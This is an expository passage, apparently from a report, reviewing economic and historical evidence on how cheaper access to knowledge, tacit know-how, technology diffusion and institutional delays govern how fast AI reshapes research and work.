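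Later work found that this collapse depends on discarding the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues (2024) kept the human-written data and added each generation's output to it, and performance stayed roughly stable. In a simple mathematical case, they proved that the error stays within about 1.6 times its starting value however many generations follow. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that filtering generated data with even an imperfect checker can also prevent collapse. The checker can be another program for a mathematical proof, but it may have to be a clinical trial for a claim about a new drug.

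## What happened when copying knowledge became cheaper

Cheaper copying speeds up invention only if people lack knowledge that somebody else has already written down. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017) that ignorance of how nature works held back technology for most of history. He calls the world before the industrial revolution one of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". People invented through luck, intuition and slow improvement, but they rarely knew why a technique worked, which made it hard to improve further.

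In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr argues that access to knowledge connects science to technology, because engineers, chemists and doctors need to find out what scientists already know about a problem. Encyclopaedias, indexes and library catalogues made this easier, and computers have made copying and searching almost free. Mokyr therefore expects that the best inventions are still to come. His argument is plausible, but he does not estimate the size of the effect. Economists have estimated it by comparing people who gained cheaper access to written knowledge with otherwise similar people who did not.

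### Printing presses and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers were working in 205 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Economists who studied productivity and income across whole economies found no effect from printing. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) instead compared population growth in cities that had a press by 1500 with growth in cities that had none, allowing for size, location, universities, political status and the security of property.

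The two groups of cities had grown at about the same rate in the 1400s. The printing cities grew faster in the 1500s, and by 1600 they had about 21% more inhabitants than otherwise similar cities. (Dittmar's headline figure of 60% is the difference in growth, not size.) The gap reached about 30% by 1700 and 35% by 1800. More than half of the 1800 gap had appeared by 1600, so the effect of printing seems more like a one-time increase in city size than a lasting increase in the growth rate, although the set of cities differs a little between periods.

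Most of the gain went to ports. Among other cities, those with a press had only a small advantage, which could be due to chance. Dittmar attributes the ports' gain to the hundreds of textbooks and manuals that printers produced for merchants, which taught them to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep accounts. These skills were most valuable where people traded over long distances. The benefits also stayed local because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days, so printers often reprinted a text instead of shipping it.

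Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow. To check this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, which influenced how early it got a press but was unrelated to its earlier growth. He again found that presses had a large effect on growth.

A more serious limitation is that Dittmar measured cities' populations rather than their incomes, for which hardly any data exist. Deaths exceeded births in the cities of the time, so they grew by attracting migrants, and some of the printing cities' gain may have been other places' loss. His estimate that printing accounted for 18% of city growth in the 1500s assumes that this did not happen.

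The study also does not measure invention. Dittmar thinks print did less to spread industrial techniques, which mostly travelled with skilled workers. Printing was one of these techniques. Few people knew how to cast metal type, and the earliest known published instructions date from 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg's first press.

### German science books at a lower price

A wartime policy provides a more direct test of the effect on research. In 1942 the American government began to seize German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) examines the books on chemistry and mathematics, whose average price fell by 25%. A standard handbook of organic chemistry fell from $2,000 to $400 a set, and one publisher sold more than 600 sets. The reprints kept the original German text, which most American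 scientists could read.

Biasi and Moser compared how often the same books were cited by authors writing in English, who benefited most from the reprints, and by authors writing in other languages. English-language citations rose from 0.26 to 0.57 per book a year, while the others rose only from 0.30 to 0.39. But American science was growing fast after the war, which would have raised English-language citations anyway. Biasi and Moser therefore also compared these books with Swiss books, which American publishers could not reprint because Switzerland was neutral. Combining the two comparisons, they estimate that the programme raised English-language citations by 67%.

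Most of the new readers seem to have worked at less wealthy institutions. By 1956 both rich and poor libraries had the reprints, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. The number of new PhDs also rose more in places near a reprinted book, according to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021). These changes took years. The increase in citations became clear only in 1947, and first loans of the books peaked around 1955, 13 years after the programme began.

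The effect was much larger in mathematics than in chemistry, although prices fell by similar amounts. Mathematicians need little besides books, but chemists also need laboratories, which cheaper books did not provide. Citations also rose more for books by scientists who had emigrated to the United States, which suggests that a book was more useful where people could also learn from someone who had mastered its contents.

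The study's main weakness is that publishers chose which books to reprint. They probably picked those they expected to sell, so a book chosen at random might have gained less. Citations show that scientists used a book, but not that they discovered more than they would have by reading something else. The study also doesn't test whether authors would have written fewer books if they had expected to lose their copyrights.

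### Patents, living materials and e-mail

Before the internet, inventors outside Washington could read and search the full collection of American patents only at special patent libraries. There were 20 in 1975, and the patent office recruited more until every state had at least one, in 1997. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2021), Furman, Nagler and Watzinger compared patenting around the new patent libraries with patenting around other libraries in the same state that kept government documents. Within 15 miles of a new patent library, patenting rose by 8% to 20%. Their preferred estimate is 18%, or about 3.2 more patents a year for every 100,000 people.

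The increase came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the region but already used elsewhere in the country, so inventors seem to have picked up ideas from further away. In an earlier version of the study, Furman and colleagues also found that the libraries' effect disappeared once the internet arrived. That is consistent with access being the cause, since inventors everywhere could then read the same patents.

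Libraries had to apply to join the programme, so the results would be misleading if librarians applied just before a local boom. Furman and colleagues cannot rule this out, but a librarian would have had to predict the right year and technologies. A comparison between regions also cannot detect effects on the whole country. For example, if patents become easier to read everywhere, companies may invest less in research because rivals can learn from it more easily.

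Patent libraries had the largest effect in chemistry, where cheaper books had helped less. The two results are compatible. Chemical patents tend to describe inventions precisely, so they are worth reading, and many of the people who filed them probably already had laboratories. Cheap access to a document helps most when it contains the knowledge its readers lack and they already have whatever else they need to use it.

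Sometimes researchers lack a living sample. Biological resource centres collect materials such as cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing), check that they are genuine and send them to other researchers. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) studied whether this leads to more research that builds on the original discovery. Important materials are more likely to end up in a centre, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the centre's effect. They therefore used cases in which materials moved to a centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific value, and compared citations of the articles linked to those materials before and after the move. They found that citations increased and that the effect grew over time. Citations alone cannot show whether researchers benefited from the sample itself or from the assurance that it was genuine.

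Bitnet, a network that brought e-mail to American universities in the 1980s, made it easier to ask questions as well as to send documents. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) combined articles from seven leading engineering journals with the dates on which universities joined the network, and found that researchers at connected universities wrote more papers together. Those at middle-ranking universities gained most, largely by working more with researchers at top-ranking ones. The effect was greatest for universities in the same area, whose researchers could also meet easily, so e-mail seems to have supplemented personal contact more than it replaced it.

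More joint papers need not mean more discoveries, but *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, a later study of the same network, found that inventors with university connections also filed substantially more patents, with the gains coming from new teams. Inventors at companies without university connections did not benefit, and patents with little relation to science did not increase.

These studies give good reason to think cheaper access speeds up invention, but the effect of each improvement is limited because the cost of access cannot fall below zero. Suppose the 18% increase from the patent libraries applied to a whole country, and researchers permanently found new methods 18% faster for the same effort. In the research equation from the growth models, with f = −2, technology would eventually be about 6% more advanced than otherwise (the cube root of 1.18 is about 1.06), and would then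 grow at its old rate.

### A laser that nobody could build from instructions

The access studies measure what people gained from documents, but not what the documents left out. The sociologist Harry Collins investigated such omissions in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and articles describing it were available to any physicist. Collins interviewed the scientists trying to build one and traced where each had got the necessary information.

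Nobody built a working laser from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Talking to someone who knew about the laser but had not built it was not enough, and even long contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success. One reason was that the builders did not know everything that mattered. The length of one electrical lead was critical, for example, but scientists who had happened to make it short had no reason at first to mention it.

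Collins studied only a small number of laboratories, and some of the knowledge they lacked was not tacit, because someone could have written it down but nobody had yet. The scientists were competitors, who often answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Once somebody notices that the length of the electrical lead matters, they can specify it in one sentence of a manual.

His later study *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) describes a similar case. Russian physicists had measured an unusually high quality in sapphire crystals, meaning the crystals kept vibrating for a very long time once set in motion. Western laboratories failed to repeat the measurement for about twenty years, until a group in Glasgow managed it in 1999 after working with the Russians in person.

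Skills that pass from person to person can disappear when nobody practises them. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). From interviews with American weapons designers, they concluded that designers spend years developing the judgement they rely on, and learn it from more experienced colleagues. They also noted that later national programmes often took longer than the first, even though more information was available to them. If a whole generation of designers retired without successors, a country might have to reinvent much of the work despite having the documents.

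This evidence is weaker than Collins's. Later programmes may have been slow because they had less money or fewer materials, and designers who want to keep their laboratories open have a reason to stress how hard their skills are to replace. But such skills do get lost. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the refurbishment of a warhead had fallen behind schedule because the government no longer knew how to make one of the materials. The government had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

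Mokyr thinks that modern societies can hardly unlearn what they have learned, especially when printing and electronic media have spread the knowledge widely. These cases are compatible with his claim because so few people had the skills. Copying protects the contents of documents very well, but a skill that only a few people practise is still as easy to lose as it was before printing.

### Know-how in people and firms

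In *Why Information Grows* (2015), the physicist César Hidalgo extends the argument from single skills to whole industries. He calls the most know-how one person can learn a "personbyte". A product that requires more than this needs several people with different skills who can work together. A firm also has a limit, so the most complicated products need a network of firms.

People acquire most know-how slowly, through practice and from others who have it. Moving an industry to a new place is even harder, because every part of the network it depends on has to be there at once. Hidalgo thinks this is why regions usually expand into products similar to those they already make, and why poor countries do not catch up simply by reading what rich countries publish.

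Suppose that a product requires ten skills and that a region has an 80% chance of having each one, independently of the others. The chance that it has all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If people could learn nine of the skills from books, the chance would rise to 80%. Making the books even cheaper would not raise it further, because the region could still lack the tenth skill.

Hidalgo's main evidence comes from trade. With the economist Ricardo Hausmann, he ranked countries by the variety of products they export and by how few other countries export the same ones. In *The building blocks of economic complexity* (2009), they found that countries that ranked higher than expected for their income tended to grow faster afterwards. This fits the theory, but export data do not measure know-how directly. A country may also export complicated products because it has reliable courts, good ports or plenty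 of capital.

Someone who buys a finished product can also use other people's know-how without having it. A hospital can buy a laser that none of its surgeons could build. The slow spread of know-how therefore limits where people can make things much more than where they can use them.

### A trial with laboratory novices

Unlike a book, a language model can answer questions, so it might supply some of what Collins's scientists could get only from colleagues. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that model a longer procedure that concerns biosecurity researchers. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks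 in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. In one, 76 people could use the internet but not language models. In the other, 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

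Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The difference is not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The results are compatible with models making success anything from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

The individual tasks showed some signs of a benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells in culture, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the first, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

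Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. This estimate is tentative because the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a harmful effect and a large benefit, and because they planned the analysis only after seeing the data.

Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single language model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what a healthy sample looks like, which may be why people with access to a model still relied on YouTube. Over the eight weeks, the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people who had a model came to find it less helpful.

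The results apply to novices working without a teacher and to models from mid-2025, which their developers have since replaced several times. Experienced biologists might benefit more from the same advice because they would be better at spotting its mistakes.

### Which skills a copied model carries

The models in the trial advised people who did the work, but other models do the work themselves. Nobody can write down how AlphaZero judges a chess position, and a person could not learn that judgement from a list of the program's parameters. But anyone who copies the program gets a player of exactly the same strength. A trained model can therefore contain tacit skill and still be as easy to copy as a text, although each copy needs hardware to run on.

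Copying works best for tasks done entirely on a computer, such as programming, translation or mathematics. The copy receives the same kind of input and produces the same kind of output as the original, so there is nothing else to transfer.

A model can also pass some of one person's skill to another. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom received suggested replies from a model trained on earlier conversations. Workers with the suggestions resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced workers gained about 30%, while the most skilled gained very little in speed. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues think the model had learned how the best workers handled customers and passed this on to the others. Customer support suited this unusually well, because nearly everything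 a good worker did was already in the text of the conversations.

Skills that depend on local conditions are harder to copy. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested it on images from other hospitals. In three of five comparisons, it did worse there than at the hospitals that supplied its training data. The same model was used everywhere, but patients and X-ray machines differed between hospitals. Doctors who change hospitals also have to adjust, so this limits copying but doesn't rule it out.

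Manual skills also depend on a body. Engineers can copy the program that controls a robot arm to another arm of the same design, but the program may need further training to work on a different or worn arm. Even a perfect description of a manual technique from a language model does not transfer the ability to perform it, as the novices found.

Part of an organisation's know-how lies in its relationships. People know which supplier they can trust and whom to ask when a machine fails. Companies might be able to copy a whole team of AI agents and its records, which would preserve the agents' working relationships. But the copies would still have to win the trust of customers and suppliers who had never dealt with them.

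A model also cannot learn from its training data what nobody has recorded. If Collins's scientists had used a model trained on every article about the laser, it could not have helped them with the electrical lead unless it could work out the problem from physics. Otherwise a person or machine would have had to build the laser, see it fail and try again. But once one copy of the model had learned to get the laser working, its developers could have given the improved model to every laboratory at once, along with any part of the skill that nobody could explain.

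## How long new technologies take to spread

A company can release a new AI model to millions of people in a single day, but those people still have to try it, learn what it is good for and often change how they work before they gain much from it. Earlier technologies took decades just to reach many countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention.

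### Working out when a technology arrived

The estimate covers 166 countries and two centuries, and includes technologies from transport, communication, computing, health care, steelmaking and electricity. Few countries recorded when telephones were first used, but many later counted them, and the shape of the growth curve from those counts shows roughly when telephones arrived.

When a technology is new to a country, each additional version adds a lot to the few already there, so use grows quickly. Growth slows as the technology matures. A simplified version of the equation is

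ln(use) = a + b · t + c · ln(t − T − D)

Here t is the current year, T is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − T − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The last term adds c/(t − T − D) to the yearly growth rate. If c is 1, it adds about 20 percentage points five years after arrival, but 2 points after fifty. A country where the growth in telephones is slowing sharply therefore probably got them later than a country where growth is steady. The full equation also allows for income, which affects how many telephones people buy.

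This method requires data from the early part of the curve. In the working version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) obtained plausible and precise lags for about two thirds of the 1,278 combinations of technology and country they examined. The lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of this variation, while differences between countries explained only 18%.

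Newer technologies spread faster than older ones. But lags shortened throughout the two centuries, so digital technology cannot be the only cause.

### Early arrival and shallow use

A country can have a technology for decades and hardly use it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and how deeply they were used. In the equation above, a later arrival moves a country's curve to the right, and shallower use moves it down.

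The average lag was 42 years, much longer than a leading economy usually takes, because two thirds of the technology-country pairs came from the poorest third of countries. The table uses the study's fitted trends to compare a technology from 1820 with one from 1983, the study's date for the internet.

| | Technology from 1820 | Technology from 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical lag in Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
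| Typical lag elsewhere | 79 years | 14 years |
| Depth of use elsewhere, relative to Western countries | 55% | 24% |

The gap in arrival dates shrank from about 42 years to 3, while the gap in depth of use widened. The trend in depth is loose, since the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation outside the West. In Comin and Mestieri's growth model, the two trends together account for about three quarters of the widening income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Late arrival explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and shallow use explained it in the twentieth.

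In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization extended the data to mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars. They found an average lag of 41 years, but the lag was only 2 years for 4G mobile networks and 56 years for solar power.

Those two figures exaggerate the advantage of digital technology. Fink and colleagues date solar power from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon cell, but they date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009. The lag for solar power therefore includes the decades engineers needed to turn an invention into an affordable product, but the lag for 4G excludes its development. Their data also end in 2023, so no measured lag for 4G could exceed 14 years.

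The study contains the first sign that depth of use is converging. After an adjustment for income, developing countries score between 98% and 135% of the level in advanced economies for 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. But these data count everyone within range of a signal, including people without a phone. For the internet, where the data measure use, the average is 44%. Digital networks can reach people in poor countries quickly without being heavily used.

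### How factories switched to electricity

The electrification of factories shows why deep use of a technology can take so long. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts running through the building, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network, owners built these factories on many floors around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed.

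*Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* divides the change to electricity into three stages.

1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the same long shafts.
2. They divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor.
3. They gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit by itself, because the building and the order of work stayed the same. Once each machine had its own motor, the building no longer had to support heavy shafts, so it could be lighter and have a single floor. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them and stop one without stopping the others. Devine (1983) concludes in *From Shafts to Wires* that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from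 the same workers and equipment.

The shift to electric power ran from about 1880 to 1930. Paul David (1990) notes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that Edison introduced his light bulb in 1879 and opened power stations in New York and London in 1881. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, and David attributes about half of that acceleration to the growing use of electric motors.

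Much of the delay in electrifying factories was reasonable. An owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little to gain from tearing it down, and engineers needed time to learn how to design a better one. Electric power also became cheaper over the period, so waiting was often the better financial choice.

David offered this history as an explanation for the weak productivity growth of the computer age, but it is a single case and does not show that every important technology needs forty years. A firm that starts using AI over the internet does not have to replace its building, but it may have to replace procedures, job descriptions and incompatible records, which can also be expensive.

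### Why productivity can fall before it rises

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how such reorganisation distorts the statistics. Suppose a company has 100 employees, who make 100 units a year. It buys new software and moves ten employees to new procedures, retraining and better records. The other 90 make 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%.

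Those ten employees have been producing something of value, but company accounts and national statistics leave most of it out. If all 100 later return to production and make 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, although output is only 20% higher than before the company began investing. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its old level, roughly in the shape of a J. The statistics understate progress while the company is investing and overstate it afterwards, when the new procedures raise output but are not counted as inputs.

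Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would make American TFP at the end of 2017 about 16% higher than in the official figures. They inferred this investment from companies' stock market value. If investors overvalued companies that used a lot of software, the estimate is too high.

The J-curve is also hard to tell apart from failure, because a company that spends years reorganising around a useless technology will show the same dip in productivity. Low productivity early on is therefore evidence neither against a new technology nor for a later boom. One has to look for the reorganisation itself or wait for the gains.

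### AI on the same clock

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare how fast AI, electricity, personal computers and the internet spread, starting from each technology's first usable product. Both work at micro1, which recruits people to help train AI systems and so has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs. But their comparison of workers relies on public surveys, so others can check it. The figures for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, come from surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

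| Technology | Start of the clock | American workers who used it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 26% after 5 years, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

By this measure, AI has spread much faster than computers and about as fast as the internet. Esposito and Zhang call its spread fast but not unprecedented. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, call the speed of AI adoption unprecedented. They work for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

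The choice of starting date explains much of this disagreement. GPT-2 was a language model that wrote passable paragraphs, but hardly anyone could have used it for work in 2019. Measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI reached 45% of workers in about three and a half years, much faster than the internet. Computers also appear to have spread faster when measured from a later date, since a quarter of workers used one three years after the IBM PC came out in 1981. Whichever pair of dates is used, the share of workers using AI is still almost twice the share that used computers at the same age.

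AI's early adoption was fast partly because it relied on several decades of earlier spending on computers, phones and networks. Households had to buy a computer and a connection before they could use the internet, whereas most people who tried ChatGPT already had both. Appel and colleagues also name existing digital infrastructure as a reason for AI's rapid adoption. This fits Comin and Hobijn's earlier finding that the main influences on how fast a country adopted new technologies were the technologies it already used, education, the type of government and openness to trade.

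AI seems to be repeating the pattern of early arrival and shallow use worldwide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Appel and colleagues compared each country's share of Claude conversations with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of conversations was about 4.6 times its population share, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Use per person was more than twenty times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria, although people could use the same website in both. These figures cover one company's product, so they would be misleading if people in poorer countries preferred a competitor's product.

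### From trying a tool to earning more with it

The share of workers who use AI is a poor guide to how much of their work it affects. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish one e-mail counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Bick, Blandin and Deming therefore also ask about hours of use. In August 2025, about 37% of American workers used generative AI for their job, but only 5.7% of all working hours involved it. On average, users spent about 15% of their working hours with it, or six hours in a 40-hour week.

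The users reported time savings equal to 1.6% of all working hours. They may misjudge how much time they save, and they do not always use that time to produce more. Even if they did, output would rise by less than 2%.

Companies have been slower than individual workers to adopt AI. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked employers whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The share that did rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025, according to Esposito and Zhang. The bureau then began to ask about AI in any business function, which also covers uses such as marketing and bookkeeping. The share was 17% at the start of the new series, but the jump from 10% reflects the broader question rather than a sudden rise in use.

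On the broader question, the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) both report that the share of American employers using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Esposito and Zhang report 24% for October 2026. Adoption has grown by roughly six or seven percentage points a year. At that pace, half of American employers would use AI by about 2030.

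These figures are consistent with the higher share among workers. Most employers are small, and the survey gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a large bank. Employees also use AI on their own initiative, sometimes without telling their employer. Esposito and Zhang point out that companies also adopted electricity and computers more slowly than workers did.

In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to play down the benefits.

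A flat share could hide progress if the companies that already profited from AI were profiting more. The J-curve also predicts a flat share while companies are still reorganising. But companies may be spending money on agents that don't earn back their cost. Competition could also hold profits down even if AI worked well, because companies would have to pass the savings on to their customers. Profit is therefore an imperfect measure of a technology's value, though it strongly influences how much a company will expand its use.

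Employment data also show little effect so far. Esposito and Zhang cite a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which ruled out effects of more than 2% on workers' earnings or hours two years after adoption. Esposito and Zhang also built a model in which AI makes computing 50% more efficient at doing people's tasks and lowers the cost of starting new projects. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once and companies need time to expand, paid hours fall by 4.6%. If the gain spreads over seven years, they never fall by more than about 0.2%.

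American payroll data up to early 2026 show no sudden fall in employment, and industries more exposed to language models have not lost noticeably more jobs than others. This counts against the sudden version of the model. But as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge, the data are consistent with both a gain that is spreading gradually and one that has no effect on employment.

### Which stages digital delivery shortens

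Digital delivery has shortened the time before people first use a new technology. It also spreads later improvements faster, because everyone who uses a model over the internet can get a new version immediately, whereas a factory owner who wanted a better electric motor had to buy and install it.

There is much less evidence that digital delivery speeds up reorganisation. Among Anthropic's business customers, Appel and colleagues found that complex tasks depended on giving the model the right background information. In many companies this information is scattered across old systems or known only to employees. Appel and colleagues suggest that some companies may have to modernise their data and change their organisation first, at considerable cost. Laws, contracts and approvals can cause further delays.

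New companies can avoid part of this work, as new factories designed for electric motors did, but they take a long time to replace old ones. In the United States, companies that hired their first employees in 1978 or later accounted for 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, according to Esposito and Zhang. If deep use of AI spread only through new companies, and they grew at that rate, it would cover less than half of employment after twenty years.

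AI may make it easier to start a company. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10% to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI can help founders most. These businesses tend to be small, and payroll data do not yet show that they have added jobs. Their growth over the next few years will be a better test than their number.

The best argument for expecting faster reorganisation is that AI could do some of it. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that skilled workers used to figure out how to apply a new technology in a new setting, and that AI itself might now do this. For example, an AI agent could convert a company's old records, write the software that connects its systems and draft instructions for staff, whereas people had to redesign factories around the electric motor themselves. Managers would still have to decide what to change,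 and employees would have to accept it, but the technical work could take weeks instead of years.

Hours of use are the most direct measure of how quickly generative AI is spreading, but the available figures support very different forecasts. In surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. If the share keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half of all hours in about 21 years, which is similar to the time factories took to adopt electric power after 1900. If it instead keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will get there in about five. Two surveys nine months apart are too few to show which forecast is more accurate, and both were done before companies began to use the more capable agents of 2026.

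## Institutions that set the pace

Part of the delay in adopting a new technology comes from people outside the company that wants to use it. A regulator may have to approve it, an insurer has to set a price for covering it, and customers have to trust it. Social scientists call the laws, organisations and settled habits behind such delays "institutions". Institutions can hold up a technology for months or decades after it works, and faster computers would shorten some of these delays much more than others.

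### Why a working technology has to wait

Approval takes time mainly because regulators want evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. AI could shorten that review by helping companies prepare applications and helping reviewers read them. But the clinical trials that come first usually take several years, mostly spent recruiting patients and waiting to see what happens to them.

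Unsettled liability also delays adoption. A hospital that uses software to read scans needs to know who pays if the software misses a tumour. Insurers base their prices on past claims, which build up only as fast as accidents happen and courts decide cases. A legislature can settle who is liable sooner. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company behind a self-driving system, rather than the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how the car drives. But the government planned to have the act fully in force only in the second half of 2027, because it first had to write the detailed rules.

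Contracts can delay automation until a fixed date. The agreement between dockworkers and their employers on the American East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated terminals until it expires in September 2030. A better robot crane does not bring that date forward, although it might lead employers to offer dockworkers more to change the agreement early.

Retraining is easier to speed up than trust. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, the least experienced workers gained most from AI suggestions, so a good assistant can apparently replace some training. Trust depends on a record of use. Developers can test a system in millions of simulated situations, but people will still want to know whether the simulation resembles the real world.

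Finally, people who would lose money from a technology may be able to block it. Wisconsin, a dairy state, banned yellow margarine until 1967, almost a century after margarine was invented. Faster machines could strengthen such resistance, since more people could lose their income at once. Compensating them would probably do more to shorten the delay than faster machines would.

### AI as an ordinary technology

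In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) base a general forecast on delays like these. They think AI could matter as much as electricity or the internet, but expect its transformative effects to take decades. In slides with the same title, Narayanan names a speed limit for each stage: researchers crowd around the same methods, AI can often do a task but not reliably, users need time to learn, and then organisations, laws and norms have to change.

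Slow adoption can also hold back the technology itself. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra says that developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions before they can learn from the failures, and that people may not want to be the test subjects.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that many of the limits on AI lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their forecast therefore does not depend on AI progress slowing down, and neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether it is right.

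This makes the forecast hard to test in the short run. It is also partly a recommendation, because Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the outside limits should stay. If people removed those limits, the forecast could fail even if its account of how institutions cause delay was right.

The restatement adds that AI often speeds up work that earlier technologies had already made fast, while the real bottlenecks remain. In law, greater productivity may simply lead both sides to do more. Suppose a court receives 100 motions a month and can decide 100. If AI helps lawyers file 200 and the court doesn't change how it works, the backlog grows by 100 a month, and after a year a new motion has to wait a year for a decision.

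Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, compare AI with institutions. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies reduce a complicated world to summaries that people can act on. A buyer can tell from the price that copper has become scarce without knowing why, and a form reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes. A language model similarly reduces an enormous body of text to statistical patterns. Farrell and Shalizi expect it to solve some problems of social organisation, worsen others and create new ones, as earlier institutions did.

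They also point out that such models gain accuracy in common cases by losing it in rare ones, and may not flag unusual cases. A benefits office could therefore process routine claims much faster but still need officials for people who do not fit the usual categories.

Farrell and Shalizi do not predict how fast any of this will happen, and they think the consequences are impossible to predict. But their history shows that institutions can speed up change as well as slow it. During the industrial revolution, new ways of organising large companies and governments helped people use new machines at scale. If AI improved coordination in a similar way, institutions could again make change faster.

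### What the critics dispute

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that institutions may absorb AI slowly, but argues that slow adoption would be evidence about institutions, not about AI. It also rejects the comparison with electricity because AI imitates human thought, whereas earlier technologies complemented it.

Slow institutions affect how fast people adopt new methods, whatever the technology. The objection to the comparison is stronger because AI might do some of the work of adoption itself, as Korinek observed. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, makes a similar point. An AI system could draft a contract or prepare the evidence for a safety review, but it could not agree to the contract on someone's behalf without that person's authorization.

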